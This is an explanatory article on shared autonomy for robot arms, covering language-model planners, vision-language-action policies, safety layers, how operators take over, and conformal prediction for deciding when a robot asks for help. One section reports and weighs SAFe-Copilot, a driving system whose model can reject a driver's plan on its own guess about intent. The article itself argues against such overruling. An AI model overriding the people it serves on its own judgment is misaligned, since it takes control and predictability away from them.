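# Shared autonomy for robot arms: language models that propose actions and people who can take over

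## What shared autonomy is and how such a system is built

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot's software both determine what the robot does. It lies between teleoperation, where a person alone controls the movements, and full autonomy, where the software works without help. The person, called the operator, may stand beside the robot or watch it through cameras from somewhere else. In some recent systems, the software includes a language model that reads an instruction in ordinary words and proposes what the robot should do next.

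Suppose a robot arm is in a kitchen with a plastic bowl, a metal bowl and a glass on the counter. An operator in another building watches through a camera and types "put the bowl in the microwave". The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one may spark in the microwave. Once the bowl is chosen, the arm still has to open the door, grip the bowl's thin rim and release it in the right place.

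The operator and the robot can divide this work in several ways. Under supervisory control, the operator sets the goal and the robot works out the movements. Under traded control, they take turns. For example, the arm opens the microwave, the operator steers the gripper onto the bowl, and the arm then carries on. Under blended control, both act at once, and a program merges the joystick command with the robot's own, often as a weighted average. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) also describes a parallel scheme, in which the operator might position the robot's hand while the robot controls its orientation or grip force.

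These categories overlap in practice. An operator who types an instruction and later takes the joystick moves from supervisory to traded control within one task. The terms are also used inconsistently. Some researchers reserve "shared control" for systems where the person sets the robot's level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" for those that adjust it automatically. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, uses the two terms interchangeably because the literature mixes them.

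An intervention is anything the operator does to change the robot's course of action, including answering a question. A takeover is an intervention in which the operator's commands replace the robot's.

### From space robots to language models

Shared autonomy began with robots that were too far away to steer directly. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control for cases where direct control was not feasible, for example because of long signal delays. The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in work on space station operations. Software there inferred the intended task from the operator's inputs and adjusted the commands to fit it. The term "shared autonomy" came with ROTEX, a robot that the German Aerospace Center sent into space in the early 1990s. ROTEX used its own sensors for small jobs such as turning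 a shaft, so fine corrections did not have to wait for a signal from the ground.

Language models came into use later in shared autonomy than in robotics more broadly. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to choose a robot's next step, though without an operator sharing control. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy published from 2020 to 2024 in three leading robotics venues. Only three used a large language model, all of them from 2024. This early work usually used the model to specify a task or to infer the operator's intent from their words.

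### One instruction, from words to motors

In the kitchen, the operator's sentence goes first to a language-model planner, usually a model that reads images as well as text. The planner proposes the next step in words, as a call to a ready-made skill, or as a few lines of code. A sensible first step is to open the microwave door, because a one-armed robot can't open it while holding a bowl. The next step is "pick up the plastic bowl".

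Each step then goes to a policy, the rule or trained model that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy may be a hand-written skill, but in many newer systems it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. A VLA outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot executes before the VLA produces the next one. In π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, each entry in the chunk contains eight numbers, one for each of the arm's seven joints and one for the gripper.

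The safety layer checks those numbers before the motors act on them. It consists of the parts that watch and limit the robot regardless of what the model proposes. A monitor estimates whether the task is failing or becoming dangerous. A safety filter changes or blocks any command that would break a stated limit, such as a maximum speed near the cupboard. If the robot must not continue and nobody controls it yet, a fallback starts, which may just be holding still. Commands that pass go to the motor controller, the arm moves a little, and the cameras take a new picture for the next chunk.

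Commercial systems also separate planning from movement. Google DeepMind's current robot software uses a reasoning model to plan from instructions and video and another model to generate the movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

Other developers have tried leaving out the VLA and letting a general language model direct the movements. How well this works depends a good deal on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes a company test with more favorable results for direct control. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, steering a two-armed robot from camera images, picked out the right object in 90% of attempts,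 compared with 30% for conventional control software. When the same model could only choose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier test.

### Where a person can step in

The levels of such a system run at very different speeds. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that a general language model in direct control of an arm pauses for seconds between movements. These pauses lengthen tasks. In an experiment described by Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Astra needed a median of 16.6 minutes to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, and succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. The same model was then given new control tools that let it adjust speeds and send several commands without waiting for another model response. The median fell to 4 minutes, and all 10 attempts succeeded.

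VLAs are much faster. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) built a shared-autonomy system around π0.5 and cut the time for computing one chunk from about 150 milliseconds to about 60. When the arm had to wait for each new chunk, the system could take in the operator's commands only eight times a second, and the motion could stall between chunks. Computing the next chunk while the arm executed the current one raised the rate to 15 times a second. Motor controllers run faster still, at tens of cycles a second or more, and at around a thousand on many arms.

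A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react even to an expected signal. In that time, a VLA running at eight hertz produces two new action chunks, and a thousand-hertz controller sends 250 commands. An operator in another building also has to wait for the network twice, once for the video to arrive and once for the command to go back.

| Level | Output in the kitchen | Typical pace | What the operator can do |
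|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | "Pick up the plastic bowl" | About a second to several seconds per step | Answer a question, reject the step or rewrite it |
| VLA or skill | A short run of arm and gripper movements | A few to about 15 updates a second | Steer or take over, but not approve each chunk |
| Safety layer | A command passed, changed or blocked | As fast as the commands it checks | Set limits beforehand, press stop |
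| Motor controller | Signals to the joints | Tens to about a thousand a second | Nothing directly |

A person is therefore well suited to choosing between the bowls, because the arm can wait for an answer. A person can also guide the gripper to the rim if the arm moves slowly enough. Software should handle preventing a collision that is a tenth of a second away.

### How often robots succeed alone

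Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots today follow scripted or teleoperated routines. A script is little use in a kitchen where the bowls are in a different place each day. An arm there needs a policy that can handle new scenes, and such policies still fail often.

Some of the broadest evidence comes from Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues' *RoboArena* (2025), a project in which evaluators at seven academic institutions run policies on the same type of real arm. The evaluators choose their own tasks and compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. From the project's records up to mid-May 2026, Song and colleagues report success rates of 46.95% for π0.5, over 667 runs, and 35.25% for its predecessor π0, over 1,125 runs. These rates are averages over the tasks the evaluators chose, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what those tasks were. On a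 simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 runs (6.4%) in the part where it did best, even though that benchmark ranks policies in much the same order as *RoboArena*.

The best recent results are far higher. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA in November 2026, and a humanoid robot using it reached 96% success on two working Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot did one repetitive task with known parts, taking metal brackets out of bins and placing them in trays in the order the cars needed them, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Google did not disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). At a 96% success rate, the robot still fails once in every 25 attempts. UA.News cites Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director,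 as saying that the remaining 4% will be difficult to close, and Parada as saying that developers have to choose between top accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models more broadly by having nine of them control a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. The task closest to the bowl and the microwave was loading a dishwasher, in which all nine models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes.

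The 47%, 96% and 61% figures can't be compared directly because they come from different robots and different tasks, and one comes from a simulation. The mix of tasks can also affect how models rank within a single benchmark. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at GPT-6 Astra's brief first place on a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. The model struggled with precise movements but did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, and a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

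Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, which Google released in July 2026, scored 74.2% on general pick-and-place with a two-armed robot and simple grippers. This older and less striking figure may be the most relevant one for the kitchen arm. Google says the model's successor has success rates 30% to 100% above earlier baselines, depending on the task. But heating a bowl of food takes at least four steps: open the door, pick up the bowl, put it in, and close the door. If each step independently succeeded 74.2% of the time and the robot could not retry, the whole job would succeed about 30% of the time. At 96% per step, it would succeed about 85% of the time. Robots that notice a failed grasp and try again will do better, though they cannot retry after dropping a glass.

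Such figures date quickly because progress is fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot benchmarks and counts the tasks on which the leading policy succeeds in at least 80% of its runs. The share of such tasks rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then reached 43% in November.

Song and colleagues measured what a person adds by asking 17 novices to rearrange a table with a robot arm, which meant opening a drawer and putting a grape, an avocado, a pen and a tube of toothpaste where they belonged. When users could only give spoken instructions and the π0.5 model controlled all the movement, the arm completed 13.7% of the work. With their shared system, which also let users take control, it completed 91.3%. In one run with the shared system, the model picked up the pen, lost sight of the cup and was about to drop the pen when control passed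 to the user, who guided it over the cup.

The same users did slightly better with the joystick alone, at 96.3%, and were slightly faster. But the shared system took less effort, with users giving active input, by joystick or voice, for 56.5% of the time and reporting less mental and physical strain. They trusted it less than the joystick alone. All of the users were able-bodied, whereas the researchers designed the system for people with motor impairments, who may find a joystick much harder to use for minutes at a time.

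## Deciding which choices belong to the person and which to the robot

The instruction "put the bowl in the microwave" leaves most choices open, including the exact goal, the object, the order of the steps, the grasp, the path, the force, when to release the object and when to stop. Shared autonomy divides these choices between the operator and the robot.

Researchers have no standard way of dividing choices between the person and the robot. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use language models and describes the research as largely exploratory, with set-ups and measures that vary widely. Direct comparisons between levels of autonomy are also rare, because most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level, according to *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*. A designer can still make good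 progress by asking four questions about each decision.

### Four questions for each decision

It makes sense to ask first how long a decision can wait, because the answer can rule out the operator regardless of other considerations. If the decision can't wait for the operator's reaction and the network delay, software has to make it, and the operator can influence it only through settings chosen beforehand.

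One way to divide the choices is by who has the relevant information. The operator knows whose lunch it is and which bowl that person likes. The robot's sensors measure how hard the gripper is squeezing, which a remote operator usually can't feel. Sometimes neither has enough information. A camera image may not show whether a shiny bowl is metal or glazed ceramic, and an operator in another building sees only the same image. In that case the arm has to move its camera, or the operator has to phone someone in the kitchen.

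The operator's interface limits what they can easily express. A robot's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, and its gripper opens and closes, but a common joystick has only two axes. The operator therefore has to keep switching between modes that change whether a push of the stick means "forward", "up" or "tilt". Typing a sentence is an easy way to name a bowl, but a joystick is better for setting a wrist angle.

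Whether the person or the robot makes a decision, it deserves more checking if an error would be serious or hard to reverse. This can change during the task. Picking up the metal bowl by mistake wastes only a few seconds if the bowl just moves across the counter, but the bowl is a hazard once it is inside a running microwave. A good place for a check is the last point at which a mistake is still easy to undo, which here is just before the microwave starts.

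For the kitchen arm, with a remote operator who has a keyboard, a two-axis joystick and a stop button, the answers might look like this:

| Decision | Cost of an error | Who has the information | Time available | What the operator can express | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low until the microwave starts | Operator | The arm can wait | A sentence | Operator |
| Object | Sparks, if the metal bowl goes in | Operator, if the image is clear | The arm can wait | A word or a click | Operator, from a list the robot offers |
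| Order of steps | Usually lost time | Mostly the planner | Seconds | Changes to a short list | Robot proposes, operator can edit |
| Grasp | A dropped bowl or broken glass | Robot for angles, both for position | About a second | Position well, wrist angle badly | Robot turns the wrist, operator can shift the hand |
| Path | A glass knocked over | Robot, if its cameras see the glass | Fractions of a second | A rough direction | Robot, though the operator can steer |
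| Force | A cracked bowl | Robot's sensors | Milliseconds | Almost nothing | Robot, under a fixed maximum |
| Release | A dropped bowl | Both | The arm can wait | One button | Robot, with the operator's consent for breakable things |
| Stop | Lost time if needless, injury if missed | Either | As little as possible | One button | Either |

The grasp row shows why it helps to split decisions further. For this operator, neither the person nor the robot is a good choice to control the whole grasp, but turning the wrist can be assigned to one of them. The assignments also depend on the equipment. With a controller that follows the operator's hand, the operator could easily indicate the wrist angle, so that choice could move to them. With a camera that reliably recognizes metal, the robot could remove the metal bowl from the list before anyone has to choose.

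### When the operator gets a say

For each decision the robot makes or proposes, the designer also has to choose when the operator can step in. One system can use different arrangements for different rows of the table.

In the most cautious arrangement, the arm waits for the operator's approval before every step, which means at least four approvals to heat the bowl. This takes little effort and protects against steps that nobody can reverse. It works only for the planner's steps, not for a VLA's action chunks, and people who have approved many good steps in a row may stop reading new ones before approving them.

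Direct tests of step-by-step approval with language-model planners are scarce. The nearest evidence is from *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), where people reviewed a robot's plan for tasks such as pouring water from a jug or wiping a tray with a sponge, then told a language model what to change. Users were satisfied with the revised plan in most cases, and some needed only one precise command. People can evidently correct a plan before the robot acts on it, but it is unclear whether they would still read each plan after reviewing dozens in a day.

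With a veto period, the planner displays "pick up the plastic bowl", waits perhaps three seconds and goes ahead unless the operator objects. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the objection another half second to return, the operator has two seconds to read, look and react. The job runs with fewer interruptions than when the robot must wait for approval, but silence may mean that the operator agrees or that they have left the room. A veto period is therefore reasonable for opening the door but a poor choice for starting the microwave.

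If a robot asks for help only when in doubt, the operator can do other things in between. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, built such a system for collecting trash in a mock home. A language model directed a mobile robot with an arm, choosing among five skills: navigate, detect, pick, place and help. When an action failed, the model could retry or call "help", which sent a written request to a remote operator. The operator steered the robot with a virtual-reality headset, did the job and reported the outcome in ordinary language, for example that the towel was now on top of a second robot. Without that report, the model would keep sending the robot to look for the towel.

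The robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of trash, and they made more progress when they could request help than when they worked alone. For easy objects, such as a partly filled bottle, their results were close to those of people teleoperating throughout. The gap was larger for crumpled paper and an empty bottle that tipped over easily. Hasegawa and colleagues' system requests help after an action has failed, which is early enough for a dropped towel. For the metal bowl, the system has to ask before it acts, so it needs a usable estimate of its uncertainty.

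When operators can take over at will, it is instead up to them to notice when they should. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised simulated robots that were still learning three tasks. They could intervene whenever they chose, and tended to do so when the robot stopped making progress. Judged by an estimate of how well the task could go from there, their action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the setting, so at least three in ten were no improvement. Operators who step in mainly when a robot stalls may also miss one that is moving steadily toward a mistake, like the kitchen arm heading for the metal bowl.

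Under continuous assistance, the operator steers and software helps with part of the movement. This avoids a sudden handover but keeps the operator busy. Mixed forms are possible. In Song and colleagues' system, a VLA moves the arm and the user gets control around moments of contact.

### Sharing the movement itself

One early use of language models in continuous assistance left all the steering to the user but changed what the joystick did. In LILAC, which Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues presented in *No, to the Right* (2023), the user began with an instruction such as "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf". Pushing the stick one way then moved the gripper to the book, and pushing it another way moved the book to the shelf. If the book arrived crooked, the user said "tilt down a little bit", and the same stick tilted the gripper. Pressing a button restored the earlier mapping.

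In LILAC, the language model, GPT-3, only judged whether a phrase depended on the objects in the scene, as "towards the blue marker" does and "to the left" does not. A separate small network, trained on demonstrations, produced the mapping. Twelve people tried LILAC on five desk tasks. They completed more of the work with it than with a version that could not take corrections, and more than an autonomous policy trained on the same demonstrations completed. There were only 50 full demonstrations, far too few to train a good autonomous policy, so the comparison with that policy is weak evidence about today's vision-language-action models.

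In *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o received a text description of where the gripper and the objects were, and chose what each of the joystick's four directions should do next. It did this at the start of a task and whenever the user paused for 1.5 seconds. Users could press a button to change what a direction did, and a second language model turned their changes into written rules for later choices.

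Ten people used a real robot arm to pour from a bottle and to put a book on a shelf, three times each. Between the first and third attempts, the average number of manual changes fell from 7.5 to 3.9 for pouring and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. On the third attempt, a version that did not learn from corrections needed about twice as many changes, so practice alone doesn't explain the drop. Tao and colleagues did not analyze completion times, so it is unclear whether fewer changes made the work faster. The model was weak at rotations. It offered the right direction 80% of the time when users needed to tilt the gripper up or down, but only 40% and 50% of the time for the two sideways rotations.

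Operators find rotation the hardest part of a movement to express, so assigning it to the robot is attractive. In *TASC* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2025), the user controlled only the gripper's position while software turned the wrist. GPT-4o listed plausible interactions from an image of the table, such as a hammer hitting a peg, and the software compared the user's movements with each candidate. As the user moved closer to the hammer, it became a more probable target, and the wrist began to turn toward a suitable grasp. When the user gave the command to close the gripper, the software took over completely for the last part of the approach. For the step after the grasp, the model only had to identify which sides of the two objects should line up, and an ordinary optimization program calculated the rotation.

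Ten novices tried the system in simulation, with a keyboard:

| Task | Time without help | Time with TASC | Key presses without help | Key presses with TASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 54.7 s | 66.4 s | 135 | 117 |
| Put a marker in a mug | 99.9 s | 54.7 s | 228 | 96 |
| Hit a peg with a hammer | 112.9 s | 72.1 s | 339 | 187 |

Help was useful when the angle mattered but otherwise slowed the task. Its benefit also depended on guessing the target correctly. When Fu and colleagues removed the list of plausible interactions, so that any graspable object counted as a possible target, the banana took 91 seconds and the marker 124.5, both slower than with no help. Fu and colleagues also expect difficulty with hinged and sliding objects such as drawers, which would make the microwave door harder than the bowl.

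*From Perception to Assistance* (da Silva, Godoy and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that keeps the operator's command dominant. An arm mounted on a four-legged robot, which stood still during the tests, copied the operator's arm movements as seen by a camera. The operator typed a target such as "wheel valve", and a vision-language model located it. Once the operator aimed within 40 centimeters of the target, the software shifted the aim a fifth of the way toward it. If the operator aimed 10 centimeters to the left of the valve, the arm would go to a point 8 centimeters to the left. The operator could always pull away from the target. The arm became fully autonomous only after the operator raised two fingers and then made a fist.

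With this help and automatic collision avoidance, one operator succeeded in all five attempts at turning a valve and all five at moving a drill. Without either, the same operator never turned the valve and moved the drill only once. The arm hit things when it had no collision avoidance, and the gripper missed when it had no pull toward the target. The autonomous mode succeeded in four of five attempts at each task, although the operator still turned the valve after the robot had grasped it. A second person also completed every attempt with the full system. A test with two people and five attempts per condition is too small to show how well the design would suit others, but it suggests that an operator can keep most of the control and still get useful help.

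### Whether the machine may overrule the operator

In all of these systems the operator picks the target. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cars, not robot arms, that can reject what the driver wants. When a driver intervenes, a vision-language model analyzes the road scene, infers what the driver is trying to do, and chooses the driver's plan, the car's own plan or a mixture of the two.

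The argument for allowing this is that people get distracted and react slowly, and always obeying them means carrying out every mistake they make. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a simulated driver who proposed the right plan in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. Always obeying the driver was, by definition, right equally often. The model's choices were right in 100%, 93% and 90% of cases. It never rejected a correct plan from the driver, which answers the most obvious objection, at least within the 40 scenarios the researchers designed. But with the least reliable driver, one in five of the driver's plans that the model accepted was wrong.

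The other results are less direct evidence about overruling a person. In a survey, 38 people agreed with the model's choices in 92% of cases, but they were judging still images and descriptions, not riding in a car that had overruled them. On a driving benchmark, the collision rate fell to 38.89%, compared with 46.11% for a car driving itself. That gain shows the value of adding human input, but not the value of being able to refuse it. The researchers say the system needs more testing with live drivers.

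The opposing view is long-standing in assistive robotics. A founding principle of Argall's laboratory is that machines should make people more able while leaving them "ultimately in control" (Argall, 2016). One argument for this view is that users know what they want, whereas software has to infer it. Another is that many people value control for its own sake, even when it makes them slower.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, chose how much a robot arm should help them reach for objects. They first tried several preset levels, including the maximum, then asked for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied, which produced 34 customized settings. In 7 cases the chosen setting was clearly slower than maximum help, and in 14 it required more switching between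 joystick modes. Some participants had evidently given up performance to keep control, although they rated the assistance as useful (5.9 out of 7).

Gopinath and colleagues do not say who chose the slower settings, so this finding cannot be attributed to injured users in particular. When participants readjusted the help for a second task, those with spinal cord injuries asked for more of it on average, while the uninjured participants reduced it.

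*Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on disabled users. Ten power-wheelchair users, five with spinal cord injuries, used a robot arm to work through the steps of making popcorn. When software did the fine movements at their request, the task took 328 seconds on average. With the joystick alone, it took 940 seconds and about 165 mode switches, and participants found it more mentally demanding. Seven of the ten still preferred the joystick. They talked about independence and a sense of accomplishment, and one replied "I'm not a coward" when told that it was possible to say "robot takeover".

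The other three preferred a version that let them request help at any point, with an investigator standing in for the software. Seven people asked for help in that version, for reasons such as tiredness, a blocked view or fear of spilling. Styler and colleagues recruited at a sports event for veterans, whose participants may be unusually independent. These volunteers also had better use of their arms than typical owners of robot arms. Everyone used the software first and the joystick second, which may have favored the joystick. People who need the arm for every meal might choose differently after a month of use.

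*SARI* (2022) reports that surveyed disabled adults who use assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. It cites two studies for this, one of them by Gopinath and colleagues, so the evidence overlaps.

Being able to stop a robot arm may not be enough to make people feel in control of it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer an arm toward objects while software supplied a varying share of the direction. The arm moved only while participants pushed the joystick, mostly at the speed they set, so they could stop it at any moment. Even so, a larger share for the software weakened their feeling that they were causing the movement, though it improved performance.

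These preferences come from people using a robot arm for themselves or imagining that they would. They matter less when a paid operator controls the arm from another building, because the safety of whoever is in the kitchen is more important than the operator's sense of accomplishment.

Even systems built around the operator's authority overrule some commands. In a test by da Silva and colleagues, the operator deliberately commanded the arm to move 6 centimeters into a traffic cone, but the controller kept it at least 18 centimeters away. This kind of rule is much easier to accept than SAFe-Copilot's overruling because the designer fixes it in advance, the operator can learn where it applies, and the operator still chooses the target. SAFe-Copilot overrules the driver based on a model's guess about what the driver meant, which the driver can't predict.

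A robot arm can usually wait for a person to decide, unlike a car in traffic, which often can't. This leaves much less reason to let a model substitute its own plan. If the operator picks a metal bowl for the microwave, the planner can point out the risk and ask for confirmation. If the kitchen's owner has set a rule against metal in the microwave, the safety layer should enforce it even after the operator says yes. Without such a rule, the operator's answer should stand.

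## Having the language model offer options and ask when it is unsure

To ask "the plastic bowl or the metal one?", a robot needs a planner that can produce both options and estimate how likely each is to be right. How easily the planner can do this depends on the form of its proposals.

### What a proposal can look like

In the loosest form, free text, the planner writes an instruction such as "take the plastic bowl over to the microwave", and a policy that follows language tries to carry it out. Free text can express almost anything, but it makes the planner's uncertainty hard to measure. A language model writes a sentence in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A long sentence therefore tends to score lower than a short one even when both are right. The model also splits its probability between sentences that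 mean the same thing, such as "pick up the plastic bowl" and "grab the bowl made of plastic".

A planner can instead call ready-made skills, as in pick_up(plastic_bowl). A program can immediately check whether the skill and the object exist. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave their planner a fixed set of actions by listing every combination of skill and object in advance. Such lists grow fast, since ten skills and 30 objects already make 300 combinations. Scoring every possible action at every step can take too much computation, as Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues point out in *ReDAct* (2026).

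Checking names also misses the kind of mistake that matters in the kitchen. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) had language models write their plans as skill calls and added a checker for unknown skills, unknown locations and broken numeric limits. The checker did not improve the models' decisions on household instructions. It accepts a call such as pick_up(metal_bowl) even when the metal bowl is the wrong object to pick up.

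Code can include conditions, such as "if the door is closed, open it first", and loops, so one proposal can cover several steps. But code is harder to review, because most operators can't read it and language models sometimes call functions that don't exist.

Proposals can also come from a policy that generates several possible movements for the arm. A second model predicts how each movement would end, and a third describes those outcomes in words. The planner then chooses among movements the arm may be able to perform.

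Proposals are easiest to check, and to show to a person, as a short list. KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), uses such a list. The language model first writes four different next steps, labeled A to D, and a program adds "E) an option not listed here". The model is then asked for the right letter. Because its answer is a single token, the probabilities of the five letters can be compared directly, and the length of the options doesn't skew the comparison. The same list can go on the operator's screen.

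Option E covers the case where all four suggestions are wrong. Without it, the model would have to divide all its probability among bad options, and one of them could look likely only because there was no better choice. An operator who picks E tells the robot what to do instead.

### From probabilities to a question

Language models that plan for robots seldom ask questions on their own initiative. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with photographs of indoor scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as "hand me my favorite drink" when several drinks are in view. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back or asked in 39.0% of cases, and a Gemini Robotics model made for planning did so in only 16.5%. Better prompts raised the Gemini Robotics model's rate to 93.6%. But every instruction in the test called for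 holding back, so a robot that questioned everything would have scored 100%, even though a useful robot also has to go ahead when an instruction is clear.

KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set its probability threshold from past cases. If the robot simply acted whenever the top option had a probability above, say, 80%, nobody would know how often it would be right, because a model's probabilities may be far from its actual accuracy.

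Suppose the designers of the kitchen arm have collected a calibration set of 80 past cases. Each contains a description of the counter, an instruction, the planner's options and the option the person wanted. The designers accept that the robot may choose wrongly in 15% of cases. All the kitchen numbers here are invented.

1. The planner gives every option in every past case a probability.
2. For each case, the designers subtract the probability of the correct option from 1. If the model gave the right bowl 0.90, the score is 0.10. If it gave the right bowl 0.25, the score is 0.75. A high score means that the model rated the right answer as unlikely.
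3. The designers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where N is the number of cases, ε is the error budget and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, so they take the 69th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.78.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks the operator.

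For "put the bowl in the microwave", the result might look like this:

| Option | Probability | At least 0.22? |
|---|---|---|
| A) Pick up the plastic bowl | 0.55 | Yes |
| B) Pick up the metal bowl | 0.30 | Yes |
| C) Pick up the glass | 0.08 | No |
| D) Look for another bowl in the cupboard | 0.04 | No |
| E) An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the operator means. If the model had given the plastic bowl 0.80 and the metal one 0.12, only the plastic bowl would have remained, and the arm would have picked it up without asking.

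The 69th score, 0.78, is the cutoff because of where a new score is likely to rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 80 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 81 places among theirs. It has a 69/81 chance, or 85.2%, of falling in one of the first 69. When it does, the correct option scores 0.78 or less and stays on the list.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. Poor probabilities raise the scores in the calibration set, so the method keeps more options and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the letters D and E over A and B. The method still reached its target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used a model from Google.

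Designers can choose a smaller error budget, but the robot will then tend to ask more often. With a budget of 5%, they would take the 77th score. If that were 0.93, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.07, and it would ask about the glass as well. A budget of 1% requires at least 99 cases. With only 80, the formula requires an 81st score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time.

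More cases also make the result more dependable. The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have collected, and the true rate for any one set varies around it. The standard deviation is about four percentage points with 80 cases and less than two with 400. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the budget further, so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labeling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

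### Several decisions in a row

With an 85% chance of choosing correctly at each of the four steps of heating the bowl, the robot would get all four right only 52% of the time if the steps were independent. But what the arm sees at step three depends partly on what it did at step two, which breaks the assumption that all cases come independently from the same source.

Ren and colleagues solved this by treating the whole job as one case. They kept only the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the probabilities in a four-step job were 0.95, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, they would keep 0.55, and the job's score would be 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the robot applies the resulting threshold at every step.

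This works because if the lowest probability clears the threshold, all the others do too, so the correct option is on the list at every step. The 85% then applies to the whole job, provided the robot has done each earlier step correctly. The threshold has to be more permissive, though, because one hard step is enough to give an otherwise easy job a high score.

In a test with a real arm, the robot had to sort three toy food items on a table according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. With a target success rate of 75%, it planned 76% of the jobs correctly, compared with 41% when it could not ask for help. But it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the jobs, so an operator looking after several such robots would have little time for anything else.

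### What the guarantee takes for granted

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains that a conformal threshold limits the overall risk of failure without verifying any individual action. It therefore doesn't guarantee a success rate for any particular kind of instruction. If 5% of the kitchen arm's instructions involve metal near the microwave, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet an 85% success target. The method also counts harmless and dangerous errors the same, so a separate safety check has to enforce any rule against metal in the microwave.

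Even the average holds only if new cases resemble the calibration set. If the designers collected their 80 cases with bowls and cups, the threshold may be wrong for foil trays. A new operator who phrases instructions differently can cause the same problem. The designers can label new cases and recalculate the threshold, but they first have to notice that the cases have changed.

The operator must also answer correctly. If the robot asks in two thirds of cases and the operator picks the wrong option once in 20 questions, those mistakes alone would lower the success rate by about three percentage points. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce such errors by asking easier questions. A vision-language model lists the visible features of each candidate object. The system then asks about a feature that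 separates the candidates well and that people find easy to name, and repeats this until one object is left. In the kitchen, "the white bowl or the shiny one?" is probably a better question than one about the left and right bowls, because a remote operator may not know whose left the robot means.

Sometimes the robot needs another view of the scene before the operator can answer its question well. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text description given to the planner contains every relevant object. If the camera can't see a ceramic bowl behind the glass, the bowl will not be among the options, and the operator, who sees the same image, may not notice that it is missing. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) proposes a system in which the robot gathers new views and bases its next question on what they show.

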